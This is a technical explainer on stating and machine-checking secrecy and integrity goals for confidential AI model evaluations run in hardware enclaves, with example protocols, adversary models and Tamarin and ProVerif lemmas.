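# Formal security goals for confidential AI model evaluation between two parties

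## The evaluation both sides want, and what a symbolic verifier checks

A confidential model evaluation tests an AI model without revealing the test to the model's owner or the model to the tester. The developer owns the model and wants to keep its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, secret. The evaluator owns the test items, usually prompts with rules for scoring the answers, and wants to keep them secret and get a true result. A formal security goal is a claim about such an arrangement, written precisely enough for a program to check it against every run the arrangement allows. These programs are called symbolic verifiers, and two prominent ones are Tamarin and ProVerif.

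The ordinary ways of testing a model force one party to give up its secret. If the evaluator sends prompts through the developer's interface, the developer receives them in plain text. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals* that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept such prompts confidential, but these protections depend on trusting the developer, and even a well-meaning developer can accidentally include the prompts in later training data. A model that has already seen the questions scores too high, and Xu and colleagues (2024), cited in the paper, found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

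The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the weights and run the tests on its own hardware. This is easy with openly published models. Developers of proprietary models rarely agree, because the weights represent a very large investment and possibly contain dangerous capabilities. Some evaluators do get access to weights for work that needs them, such as probing internal activations. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that received unencrypted frontier weights just to keep a benchmark private.

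The two parties can protect their secrets by putting both into a computer that neither can look into. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind and four partners did this.

### Enclave, measurement, attestation report

An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator. It can be as small as a piece of one program or as large as a whole virtual machine. When an enclave starts, the chip generates a fresh encryption key and uses it to encrypt whatever the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who copies the memory gets ciphertext. The key sits in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops.

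However, the data owner is remote and cannot see whether an enclave exists or what runs in it, so an operator could promise one program and run another.

A measurement deals with the second doubt. It is a hash of the software in the enclave, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. Each layer, from the firmware up to the application, hashes the next before handing over control. The hash alone doesn't show what source code the software was built from, so the developers also have to make their builds reproducible. Anyone can then compile the public source, get an identical file, and compute the expected measurement.

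An attestation report carries the measurement to the outside. Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn (2023), in *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves*, set out the version for Intel's SGX enclaves, which Intel calls a quote, as four fields:

```
report = (measurement, platform, data, signature)
```

The platform field describes the chip and its firmware. The data field holds whatever the enclave put there. The signature covers the other three fields, and the chip vendor certifies the signing key. The recipient checks the vendor's signature on the key's certificate, then the signature on the report, and compares the measurement and the data with the expected values.

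The data field links the report to an encrypted channel and shows that the report is new. In the design of Trask and colleagues, the enclave creates a key pair when it starts and puts the public key into the report. A channel encrypted to that key therefore ends inside the measured software. Without the key in the report, the channel might end at another machine that merely has a valid report to show. The recipient also supplies a nonce, a random value never used before, and rejects any report that does not contain it, so that an operator cannot reuse an old report.

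Both parties must still trust the vendor. If the secrets inside the chip leak, or the vendor mishandles its certification keys, forged reports will pass every check. The lowest-level firmware is closed source, and nobody outside the vendor can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues say the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee.

### One enclave, two users

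That guarantee protects one customer from one cloud operator. The customer chose the software, so they have little reason to fear it. An evaluation puts two customers in the same enclave, so the danger now comes from the software.

Suppose the developer supplies the program that loads the weights and answers the test items, and the program also copies each item into a log that the developer collects afterwards. The developer then learns the evaluator's test items, even though the operator has seen nothing, the measurement is correct and the signature is valid. This can happen because attestation establishes which program is running, not whether that program is harmless.

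The obvious fix is for both parties to read and agree to all the code, check the measurement, and only then upload anything. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, outputs the answer and deletes everything.

An evaluation is harder because some of the code is secret too. The developer's inference code can reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's scoring code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code, provided the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The idea is sound within its limits but laborious, and in their own pilot the evaluator knowingly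 accepted some code that nobody could inspect or restrict to the list.

So whether each party's assets stay secret from the other depends on what the enclave sends, to whom, and after which checks. The protocol defines these steps, and it can be wrong even when the hardware and encryption are flawless.

### Messages as terms, and the attacker who runs the network

The symbolic model is a way of looking for errors in the protocol alone. As *AutoTam* (2026) explains, it replaces the concrete bitstrings of real messages with abstract terms, which makes automated checking much easier. The term `senc(m, k)` stands for message m encrypted under key k. One equation gives the whole meaning of encryption:

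```
sdec(senc(m, k), k) = m
```

Decrypting with the right key returns the message. No equation covers the wrong key, so a party that holds `senc(m, k)` without k can store or forward the term but cannot recover m from it. This is the assumption of perfect cryptography. Similarly, only the holder of a private key can make a signature, which anyone with the public key can check.

The attacker in this model goes back to a 1983 paper by Dolev and Yao. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* (Syverson and Cervesato, 2001) describes it as a very strong adversary that receives every message between honest parties and can read, block, alter or redirect it, or invent a new one. *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif* (Morio, Ivanov and Künnemann, 2026) lays out the few rules that express these abilities in Tamarin. The attacker learns whatever a party sends, knows all public names, can generate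 fresh random values, and can apply any available function to terms it already knows. It can then send any term it knows to any party as if it were an ordinary message.

*The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) notes that this attacker cannot exploit a weak algorithm or time a computation. That leaves mistakes of logic, which are easy to make. *ProVerif 2.05*, the manual by Blanchet, Smyth and colleagues (2023), gives an example. A server picks a fresh key, signs it together with its own name, and encrypts the result for the client. The client checks the signature and sends a secret under that key. The signed part doesn't name the client, so a dishonest participant can open a session with the server, receive the signed key, re-encrypt it for a second client and pose as the server. The second client then sends her secret under a key the impostor knows, and the impostor can read it without breaking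 the cipher. Adding the intended client's name to the signed part stops the attack.

An attacker can do more when a protocol uses enclaves. Antonino and colleagues used Tamarin to check their own attestation protocol against an attacker that can start enclaves of its choice and take over some of the hardware platforms.

### Events, traces and two kinds of property

A claim about a protocol needs something to refer to. Take a small challenge and response, in which Alice sends Bob a nonce n and Bob signs it with his private key skB:

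```
Alice → Bob:  n
Bob → Alice:  sign(n, skB)
```

An event is a marker in the model which records that a party reached a certain step with certain values. Events change nothing in the protocol, and the attacker learns nothing from them. Two are enough here:

```
Bob, just before he sends the signature:   Answered(n)
Alice, after she has checked it:           Accepted(n)
```

A trace is the sequence of events that one possible execution leaves behind. An execution may contain any number of sessions. Here are two traces of the little protocol:

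```
Answered(n1), Accepted(n1)
Answered(n1), Answered(n2), Accepted(n2)
```

In the second, the attacker has blocked Bob's first answer and Alice has tried again with a new nonce.

A trace property is a claim that one can check on each trace separately. The protocol has the property if every one of its traces passes:

```
For every n: if Accepted(n) occurs at time i,
then Answered(n) occurs at some time j before i.
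```

Both traces pass. A trace consisting of `Accepted(n3)` alone would fail, and the verifier searches for a way the attacker could cause one. There is none as long as Bob's key stays secret. The model must record `Answered(n)` before Bob sends the signature. Otherwise Alice could accept before the event is recorded, and the property would fail even though nothing is wrong with the protocol. The property is also rather weak, since it can hold even if Bob thought he was answering someone else. Gavin Lowe's 1997 hierarchy ranks stronger properties of this kind. Secrecy is also a property of traces, and it holds if the attacker derives the secret in none of them.

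An equivalence property compares two versions of a protocol and claims that the attacker cannot tell which one is running. Suppose Bob and Carol both answer challenges, and neither wants outsiders to know who answered:

```
Version 1:  Bob → Alice:    sign(n, skB)
Version 2:  Carol → Alice:  sign(n, skC)
```

The claim is false, because the attacker has both public keys and can try Bob's on the signature. But neither private key leaks in either version, so a search for traces in which the attacker learns one finds nothing. The *Property Specification* chapter of the Tamarin Prover manual gives a similar example with encryption. A protocol publishes a value a, keeps a value b secret, and sends one of the two encrypted under a public key. The attacker never derives b, but can encrypt a, compare the result with the message, and so learn which value the message contains. Test items can leak the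 same way if someone can guess a prompt and has something to compare the guess with.

### Why "the weights are safe" is not yet a claim

No verifier can check the claim "the weights are safe" because it doesn't specify whom they are safe from, at what time, or which failures are allowed as exceptions.

The most obvious omission in a claim that the weights are secret is whom they are secret from. Weights in an enclave may be safe from the cloud operator but exposed to the evaluator, if the evaluator's code can write them out. It also matters which party makes the claim. In another example from the Tamarin manual, Alice encrypts a fresh value with Bob's public key and sends it to him, and both claim that the value is secret. Alice is right, but Bob is not entitled to the claim, since anyone can encrypt a value under his public key and put Alice's name on the message. Similarly, a developer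 that has checked a report before uploading can have good grounds for calling the weights secret, while an enclave that only receives a file has none.

The example also shows why it matters when a key leaks. If Bob's private key leaks a year after Alice sends her value, an attacker who stored the message can then read it. The protocol therefore keeps the value secret only if the key never leaks. It fails a stronger requirement, called perfect forward secrecy, that the value stay secret unless the key leaked before Alice sent it. Weights that will still be worth stealing next year seem to need the stronger requirement.

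Every security goal needs some exceptions, because no protocol can help if the developer's own staff publish the weights. But if the exceptions cover every conceivable failure, any protocol meets the goal. To write the exceptions, the two parties have to say whom they trust. A goal such as "the evaluator never learns the weights, even with the cloud operator's help, unless someone obtained the chip vendor's signing key before the upload" is still in English, but one could try to refute it.

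### What Tamarin and ProVerif take in and give back

A user gives Tamarin Prover a model of the protocol, a description of the adversary and the properties to check. The model consists of rewriting rules. Each rule lists the facts that a step requires, the events it records and the facts it produces. Tamarin returns either a proof that covers arbitrarily many parallel sessions or a counterexample, which is a trace of an attack. The general problem is undecidable, so the search may never finish, in which case the user can guide the proof by hand.

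ProVerif takes a small program, declarations of the cryptographic functions, and a list of queries. The program is written in a variant of the applied pi calculus, a language for processes that run side by side and exchange messages. ProVerif translates the program into logical if-then clauses and reports whether each query is true or false. The translation is approximate, which makes ProVerif fast but lets it derive attacks that could never happen. According to Blanchet and colleagues, when ProVerif prints a full attack trace, the attack is real.

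Tamarin and ProVerif seldom disagree. Morio and colleagues translated 121 Tamarin models for ProVerif, and the answers matched in 237 of the 238 tasks where both tools gave a definite answer, excluding protocols that use XOR. ProVerif was faster in 316 of the 344 tasks that both tools completed. A proof from either tool applies only to the model. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) states that a successful Tamarin proof covers all traces that the model admits under its stated assumptions. If the modelled enclave outputs only a score, the verifier will find no leak through a log file, even if the real software writes one.

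## Writing down the protocol, its events and its adversaries

Several projects have already described in plain English what a confidential evaluation should guarantee. Someone drafting formal goals can start from these descriptions but will have to settle much that they leave open.

### What existing designs promise

The longest list of requirements comes from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. In their design, a model provider and an auditor load a model, audit code and a dataset into an enclave, which runs the audit and publishes an attested result. They set six goals:

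- G1, model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- G2, audit verifiability: the attestation ties the outputs to an approved version of the audit.
- G3, confidentiality: the weights and the audit data stay secret.
- G4, transparency: anyone can look up hashes of the enclave's base image, the model and the audit, and can check the build steps.
- G5, statelessness: no residue of one session's prompts survives into another.
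- G6, output verifiability: someone who uses the model later can check that an answer came from the audited model.

They also define two kinds of adversary. A1 is on the network and can intercept, alter or forge messages, but denial of service is out of scope. A2 has physical or privileged access to the machine and can take snapshots of its memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state, or exploit side channels (such as leaks through timing). They defend against A2 with isolation and memory encryption, which do not by themselves prevent a rollback.

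The adversaries do not include the provider or the auditor, even though Schnabl and colleagues want to protect sensitive data even when these two distrust each other, and run the submitted code in a sandbox in case it is malicious. No goal covers who sent what. G1 fixes which weights the enclave loaded, but in the protocol as printed, anyone with the enclave's public key could have uploaded them, because uploads are not signed. Schnabl and colleagues also leave replay prevention to whoever builds the system.

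Google DeepMind and its partners announced their double-blind pilot in August 2026. Trask and colleagues explain its guarantees in terms of privacy and veracity, and define both by what a cloud provider could do wrong. A provider violates privacy by looking at the data on its machines, and veracity by pretending to run the requested program while running another and returning false results.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before. They covered hazards such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical and biological weapons. The evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI verification. The enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud, with memory encryption by Intel and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second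 evaluation of the same model with its own private prompts.

The parties used PySyft, an open-source library from the non-profit OpenMined, to organise the work. One party launches and pays for the enclave, which gives that party no privilege except the power to switch it off. Both parties request a signed measurement. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark, so that each can write code that works with the other's asset. Then they upload the real assets and the code, review each other's code, and approve the run. The enclave executes only what both have approved, and releases the result to one or both parties, as they chose beforehand.

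In its evaluation, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff scored them outside the enclave. This raises the question of whether the developer may see the outputs. Isaac and colleagues promise only that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* extends this promise to the responses. A goal that protects only the prompts would let the developer read every response, and responses often repeat the question or reveal its subject.

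Trask and colleagues extend their privacy argument from one customer to two by restricting what each party's hidden code can call, but they don't give a similar argument for veracity. Code that cannot send anything out of the enclave can still produce its answers with a model other than the one the evaluator expects.

In an earlier trial, in 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and the AI company Anthropic used public stand-ins for both secrets. The model was GPT-2, and the test was a five-row sample of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers. The trial ran in a confidential container on Microsoft Azure, again with an H100. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they assessed perceived trust, usability and bureaucratic burden because they were studying how two organisations jointly approve a computation, not the attestation. Agreeing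 on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the assets, run the code and return the results.

Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that AISI kept its questions private and Anthropic kept its weights private, but Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code. They mention a safeguard against swapping the audited model for an unaudited one only as a possibility for future setups. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular, and Anthropic's access to AISI's code is consistent with that claim.

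*Cove* (2026) is a framework for audits among several parties that distrust each other and hold private weights, code or data. It builds audits by chaining reusable attested computations, whereas earlier systems needed a custom protocol for each audit scheme. Its developers have used it to run a confidential benchmark on Intel hardware.

| Design | Stated requirements | Whom the parties need not trust | Left open |
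|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | G1 to G6 | Network attackers; people with access to the machine | A dishonest provider or auditor; who sent each upload; replay |
| 2026 pilot (Trask and colleagues) | Privacy and veracity, for both customers | The cloud provider; the other customer's hidden code | How the evaluator knows which model answered; whether responses are secret from the developer |
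| 2024 trial (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) | Secret weights and questions; both parties approve all code | The cloud provider and the holder of the cloud account | A swapped model; secrecy of the evaluation code |
| *Cove* | Joint certification without revealing private artifacts | The other parties | In the abstract, any exact claim of secrecy or agreement |

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a machine-checked model of any of these designs or of any other two-party evaluation. The papers and posts on the first three contain none. Cove's abstract mentions open-source code but not a proof.

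The closest published work uses Tamarin to model enclaves that serve other purposes. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) verifies how users can check the results of functions run on a cloud service. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) covers an enclave that coordinates training across many clients' devices, and *PRA-TLS* (2026) covers the attestation of a client application. An evaluation can reuse their techniques but needs different security goals.

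### The example protocol

The protocol below is small enough to check by hand and contains everything the goals refer to. D is the developer, E the evaluator and X the enclave. `aenc(x, pk)` stands for x encrypted under the public key pk, so that only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

```
1.  D → X:     nD
    E → X:     nE

2.  X → D, E:  pk, nD, nE, report
               report = sign((c, pk, nD, nE), skP)
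               s = (c, pk, nD, nE)

3.  D → X:     aenc((w, sign(w, skD)), pk)
               w = (D, E, s, m, x_m)
    E → X:     aenc((u, sign(u, skE)), pk)
               u = (D, E, s, h, t, x_h, x_t)

4.  X:         r = eval(m, h, t)
    X → D, E:  result, sign(result, sk)
               result = (c, s, r, com_m, com_h, com_t)

5.  D and E check the signed result and accept.
```

In step 1 each side sends a nonce. In step 2 the enclave generates a private key sk and a matching public key pk, then returns an attestation report. The report covers the measurement c, pk and both nonces, and these four values make up the session s. The hardware platform signs the report with its key skP. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* uses nearly the same form, in which the enclave signs its identity, a fresh nonce and other data with a key derived from the hardware.

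Before continuing, each side checks the report, including its own nonce and the agreed measurement c. D cannot tell whether nE came from E, but this is harmless because the enclave later requires both sides to submit under the same s.

In step 3, D submits the weights m, and E submits the harness h and the test items t. Each signs its submission together with both names and the session s, then encrypts the result to pk. Without the signature, anybody could upload weights in D's name, because pk is public. If D's submission didn't name E, another evaluator could take E's place in the session and run its own harness on weights that D meant for E's tests. The enclave proceeds only if the two submissions name the same D, E and s. Because s is signed, a submission is valid in one session only, so an attacker who had obtained an old submission, perhaps by breaking an earlier enclave, could not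 encrypt it to a new enclave and have it accepted.

In step 4 the enclave runs the evaluation and signs the score r, together with commitments to everything that went into it:

```
com_m = commit(m, x_m)
com_h = commit(h, x_h)
com_t = commit(t, x_t)
```

The owner of each secret picks its x value at random. Without these values, anyone could confirm a guess at the test items by hashing it. D knows x_m and can check that com_m matches its own weights, but it cannot open com_h or com_t. E can check the harness and the test items but not the weights. The measurement c appears twice in the result, once inside s, so that a reader who only wants to know which software produced the score can find it easily.

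In step 5, each side checks the enclave's signature against pk, checks that s is the session it took part in, and compares the commitments with its own secrets. If all three checks pass, it accepts the score.

The example simplifies in several places. It uses one key pair for both decrypting and signing, where a real system should have two. It has a single platform key, which stands for all the machines the chip vendor has certified. It sends the score in the clear, which assumes that both sides mean to publish it. The function `eval` has no equations, so an attacker who sees r learns nothing about m, h or t from it. A harness that printed the weights as its score would break this assumption.

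The example also assumes that everyone, including the enclave, has the right public keys for D and E. Similarly, *Confidential Serverless Computing* verifies a design that doesn't specify how a user and a function provider exchange a key, so its model includes a secure channel for the exchange. Such assumptions are legitimate as long as the specification lists them, since somebody has to make them true before the proof applies to a real system.

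The measurement c covers the program that receives the submissions, checks them and runs the harness. Both sides must have reviewed this program. The measurement could also cover the rules of the particular evaluation. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for joint computations in general, by including in the attestation evidence a manifest that lists the participants, their components, the permitted data channels and the authorised outputs. In the example, such a manifest would let c fix who receives the score.

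If the program itself must stay private, D and E need some other reason to trust c. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a different design from the similarly named one by Schnabl and colleagues, uses a trusted builder inside an enclave. The builder compiles the private source code and certifies that source code with a given hash produces a program with a given measurement. The example avoids this complication by assuming that the program is public.

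### Five events

Goals refer to events, so the specification has to fix which party records each event, when, and with which values. Five are enough here.

| Event | Recorded by | When |
|---|---|---|
| `SubmitW(D, E, s, m)` | D | just before it sends the weights |
| `SubmitT(D, E, s, h, t)` | E | just before it sends the harness and test items |
| `Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r)` | the enclave | after it has checked both submissions and computed r, before it sends the result |
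| `AcceptD(D, E, s, m, com_h, com_t, r)` | D | after all its checks in step 5 |
| `AcceptE(D, E, s, com_m, h, t, r)` | E | after all its checks in step 5 |

Each event's arguments include only what the relevant party knows. D never sees the harness or the test items, so `AcceptD` can contain only the commitments to them, and `AcceptE` contains a commitment in place of the weights. Only the enclave sees everything, so only `Ran` contains all three secrets and the score. Putting t into `AcceptD` would mean that the developer already has the test items.

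When nobody interferes, a run leaves this trace:

```
SubmitW(D, E, s, m)
SubmitT(D, E, s, h, t)
Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r)
AcceptD(D, E, s, m, com_h, com_t, r)
AcceptE(D, E, s, com_m, h, t, r)
```

The two submissions can come in either order, and so can the two acceptances. A trace with `AcceptE` and no `Ran` before it would mean E had accepted a score nobody computed.

In Tamarin, where events are called action facts, an event sits in the middle of the rule for the step that records it. The enclave's rule in step 4 looks roughly like this:

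```
rule Run:
  [ Waiting(s, sk), In(submission of D), In(submission of E) ]
--[ Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r) ]->
  [ Out(signed result) ]
```

`In` and `Out` mark messages received and sent. `Waiting`, the enclave's state before the run, is a linear fact. The rule uses it up, so an enclave can run only one evaluation per session. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* also uses a linear fact to link the steps of its enclave. Making `Waiting` linear assumes that the hardware prevents an operator from rolling a virtual machine back to the moment before the run, which would restore the waiting state. Including the rollbacks that Schnabl and colleagues mention requires a rule that restores the fact.

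Only an enclave running the agreed program records `Ran` in the trace. If the operator loads a different program, the hardware reports a different measurement.

### Five adversaries

Listing everyone involved and what they control helps identify the adversaries. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* does this for deployments involving a model provider, a company with its own data and a platform operator. It sets out what each party owns or controls, what the others trust it for, and what they do not trust it with. Applying the same method to an evaluation gives five adversaries.

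The network attacker is built into every symbolic verifier and covers A1 of Schnabl and colleagues. It can block any message, so none of the goals can guarantee that an evaluation will finish.

The cloud operator runs the machine, so it can start and stop enclaves at will and send them any messages. It can also load its own software into an enclave and get a genuine report for it. In the model, a rule gives the attacker a signed report over any data and any measurement except c. Without this rule, the verifier would never test whether D and E compare the measurement with the expected one, and a protocol that omits the comparison could pass verification.

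A dishonest developer and a dishonest evaluator each get a rule as well. It hands the party's signing key to the attacker and records that this has happened:

```
rule Corrupt:
  [ !LongTermKey(A, skA) ] --[ Corrupt(A) ]-> [ Out(skA) ]
```

After `Corrupt(D)`, the attacker can do anything D could do, including choosing the weights, signing them as D, departing from the protocol at any point and reading whatever the enclave sends to D. The party's name in the event matters because E may evaluate many developers, some of them dishonest, and the corruption of one should not excuse a leak in E's session with another.

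The last adversary has broken the platform. The event `BreakP` records that the attacker has the platform key skP and the private keys of the platform's enclaves. The attacker can then forge a report for any measurement, including c, and decrypt every submission. Schnabl and colleagues discuss running an audit on several makers' hardware so people can choose which attestation to believe. They note that this makes the result more trustworthy but puts the secrets at greater risk, since one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

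| Adversary | In the model | Excuses failure of D's goals | Excuses failure of E's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacker | built in | no | no |
| Cloud operator | reports for any other measurement | no | no |
| Dishonest developer | `Corrupt(D)` | yes | no |
| Dishonest evaluator | `Corrupt(E)` | no | yes |
| Broken platform | `BreakP` | yes | yes |

These adversaries can work together, and the verifier treats them as one attacker with all their powers. In the 2026 pilot, several of them would have been the same company, because Google both developed the model and ran the cloud. AVERI's prompts therefore had to stay secret from a developer that also operated the machine.

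### Whose corruption may excuse a failure

The "yes" entries in the table make up the compromise clause of each goal, the list of corruptions after which a failure doesn't count. For the secrecy of the test items the goal reads:

```
If SubmitT(D, E, s, h, t) occurs, the attacker never derives t,
unless Corrupt(E) or BreakP occurs.
```

Specifications of ordinary protocols usually allow secrecy to fail if either party is compromised. When Alice and Bob agree on a key, both of them know it, so if Bob is corrupt the attacker has the key, and no protocol could prevent that. *Confidential Serverless Computing* defines secrecy as secrets remaining undisclosed "unless explicitly compromised", which is a reasonable summary for most protocols. For an evaluation, the definition also needs to specify who was compromised, because the value of the goal depends on it.

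Suppose a drafter adds `Corrupt(D)` to the exceptions, as is usual, and someone changes step 4 so that the enclave sends D a copy of the test items that only D can decrypt. The attacker can then learn t only by corrupting D, which the exception permits, so the verifier reports that the goal holds even though the protocol gives the test to the party being tested. With `Corrupt(D)` removed, the verifier finds the attack, in which the attacker corrupts D, receives the copy and decrypts it.

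Each side's goals must hold even when the other side is the attacker, and the compromise clause must not include the other side's corruption. For example, D's weights must stay secret even if the attacker has E's signing key and E submits any harness it likes.

The rule also affects which events a goal can mention. E might want to claim that whenever `AcceptE` occurs, `SubmitW` occurred earlier with the weights behind com_m. But a dishonest D doesn't follow its part of the protocol and doesn't record its events. The attacker signs the weights with skD, the enclave runs them properly, E accepts a correct score, and the trace is:

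```
Corrupt(D)
SubmitT(D, E, s, h, t)
Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r)
AcceptE(D, E, s, com_m, h, t, r)
```

E's claim fails here, even though E got what it wanted. Adding `Corrupt(D)` to the exceptions would make the claim true again, but useless against a dishonest developer. E should instead claim that `Ran` occurred, because the enclave records that event correctly however D behaves. The link from `Ran` back to `SubmitW` is still worth stating as D's goal that nobody else can have a model evaluated in D's name. That goal can properly include `Corrupt(D)` as an exception, because the corruption is D's own.

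`BreakP` also needs care, because an exception for it can cover misconduct by the other party. In the 2026 pilot, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, Google's services sign and verify the attestation report, which increases the trust an evaluator must place in Google. If `BreakP` includes misuse of those services, an AVERI goal that allows the exception no longer protects AVERI against the developer's own company. The 2024 trial did not have this problem, since NVIDIA and Microsoft checked the attestation and Anthropic supplied the model. A specification can address the problem by defining a separate event for each holder of an attestation key and excluding from E's exceptions the event of any holder that belongs to D.

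## Stating secrecy for weights and test items

The developer's secrecy goal for the weights is a trace property with two exceptions. In Tamarin's notation it looks like this:

```
lemma weight_secrecy:
  "All D E s m #i #j.
     SubmitW(D, E, s, m) @ i & K(m) @ j
     ==> (Ex #k. Corrupt(D) @ k) | (Ex #k. BreakP() @ k)"
```

`All` and `Ex` stand for "for all" and "there exists", and `@ i` gives the time of an event. `K(m)` is a built-in event that marks the attacker learning m. So if D submitted m and the attacker knows m, someone must have compromised D or the platform. ProVerif can express the same claim, because its queries can combine events with the attacker's knowledge, as the ProVerif manual by Blanchet and colleagues explains:

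```
event(SubmitW(D, E, s, m)) && attacker(m)
  ==> event(Corrupt(D)) || event(BreakP)
```

E's claim for the test items is the mirror image:

```
lemma item_secrecy:
  "All D E s h t #i #j.
     SubmitT(D, E, s, h, t) @ i & K(t) @ j
     ==> (Ex #k. Corrupt(E) @ k) | (Ex #k. BreakP() @ k)"
```

The claim for the harness is the same, with `K(h)` in place of `K(t)`. These are all claims of weak secrecy, which holds as long as the attacker never derives the whole value.

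Adding `Corrupt(E)` to the exceptions in the weight claim would be the same mistake as adding `Corrupt(D)` to the claim for the test items. Suppose the enclave helps E to debug a crashing harness by sending a dump of its memory, encrypted so that only E can read it. The dump contains the weights, so a dishonest evaluator gets the model:

```
Corrupt(E)
SubmitW(D, E, s, m)
K(m)
```

This trace violates the original claim but satisfies the longer version. If D uses new weights in every session, Tamarin will report a proof, even though E was the party D most wanted to keep the weights from.

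The mistake is easier to notice if the model lets D submit the same weights to several evaluators, as real developers do. Suppose D submits m to an honest E and to a dishonest E2, and E2 finds m in a crash dump. The weakened claim allows the leak in E2's session because E2 is corrupt. But m also appears in `SubmitW(D, E, s, m)`, where neither party is corrupt, so even the weakened claim fails, which alerts the drafter.

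### An exception list that describes the protocol

*Confidential Serverless Computing* contains a secrecy lemma for Hacher, a system that runs short cloud functions inside enclaves. Put in words, the lemma is:

```
If Secret(s) occurs at time i, then
  the attacker never learns s, or
  some agent A is compromised and KnowSecret(A, s) occurs at i.
```

The model uses `KnowSecret(A, s)` to mark each agent A that is allowed to see s, and these agents are the exceptions. For a user's input to a function, the exceptions are the user, the enclave's trusted monitor and the company that provides the function. The Hacher team found that the lemma failed whenever they removed an agent from one of these lists. They had to include the function provider because it holds the private key that decrypts users' input.

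A minimal list is a good way to find out who can read a secret under a given protocol, but the two parties to an evaluation also need to decide who should be able to read it. If an evaluator used Hacher to send test items to a developer's model, E would be the user and D the function provider. The lemma would hold even though D could decrypt every item. D and E should therefore agree on the exceptions before anyone builds the formal model. If the proof then fails, they should change the protocol rather than the list.

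Removing exceptions from the list is still a useful check. In the example protocol, the weight claim holds even without the `Corrupt(D)` exception, because the corruption rule gives the attacker only D's signing key, which cannot decrypt anything. To represent a developer whose staff leak the model, the rule must also give the attacker D's stored weights, and the exception then becomes necessary.

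The Hacher team also tried a forward-secrecy version of the lemma. Tamarin found an attack in which anyone who records requests and later obtains the function's private key can read them all. The team put this attack out of scope.

The example protocol gives each enclave a fresh key pair, so a later leak of D's or E's long-term key exposes nothing. A later break of the platform can still expose the weights, because `BreakP` as defined reveals the private keys of all the platform's enclaves, including those that have finished. An attacker who stored D's upload can therefore decrypt it years afterwards. If real enclaves destroy their keys when they stop, this definition gives the attacker too much power, and the model should let `BreakP` reveal only the keys of running enclaves. D can then claim that the weights stay secret unless someone breaks the platform before the enclave stops. A cut-off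 at the moment of upload would be too early, since the enclave still needs its key to decrypt the weights.

### What a bare hash gives away

Weak secrecy doesn't cover an attacker who can check a guess. Suppose the enclave published `hash(q)` for each test item q instead of a commitment. Someone who suspects that E took its questions from a certain textbook could hash every question in the book and look for matches. A laptop can do this for fifty thousand questions in under a second. Weak secrecy would still hold, because the symbolic model treats each test item as a fresh random value that the attacker cannot produce. The attacker therefore never has a guess to check, and no equation recovers q from `hash(q)`.

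A single hash over the whole test set is harder for an attacker to exploit, because the attacker must have every item in the right order. Someone with a leaked copy of the test can still use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine.

A published hash also leaks information about the weights. Nobody can guess the weights, but a thief selling a stolen copy can use the hash to prove that the copy is real. If results published under two model names share a hash, they also reveal that the developer has sold one model under both names. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, the attestation binds plain hashes of the model, the audit code and the dataset to the result, and the enclave publishes the attestation in a public log. This meets their confidentiality goal if confidentiality means weak secrecy, but not if it also means keeping outsiders from confirming that a copy is real.

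ProVerif has a test for this kind of leak, which its developers designed for passwords. The query `weaksecret t` checks the following equivalence, where ≈ means that no attacker can tell the two sides apart:

```
P | phase 1; out(c, t)   ≈   P | phase 1; new t'; out(c, t')
```

In phase 0, the attacker interacts with the protocol P as usual. In phase 1, after P ends, the attacker receives either the true t or a fresh value t' unrelated to P. If it can tell which one it has, it can also check guesses. For example, if `hash(t)` is published, the attacker can hash the value it received and compare. The query also works for m, even though weights are nothing like a password, because receiving the true m is the same as finding a leaked copy.

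The ProVerif manual illustrates the query with a simple voting protocol, in which the attacker can encrypt each candidate's name under the administrator's public key and see which result matches a ballot. Randomised encryption, which gives a different ciphertext every time, stops the attack.

Commitments do the same for the published result, provided that E chooses a new x_t for every session and does not compute it from t. If E reused x_t, equal commitments would show that two developers faced the same test. Anyone who guessed t could compute both x_t and the commitment if x_t were derived from t.

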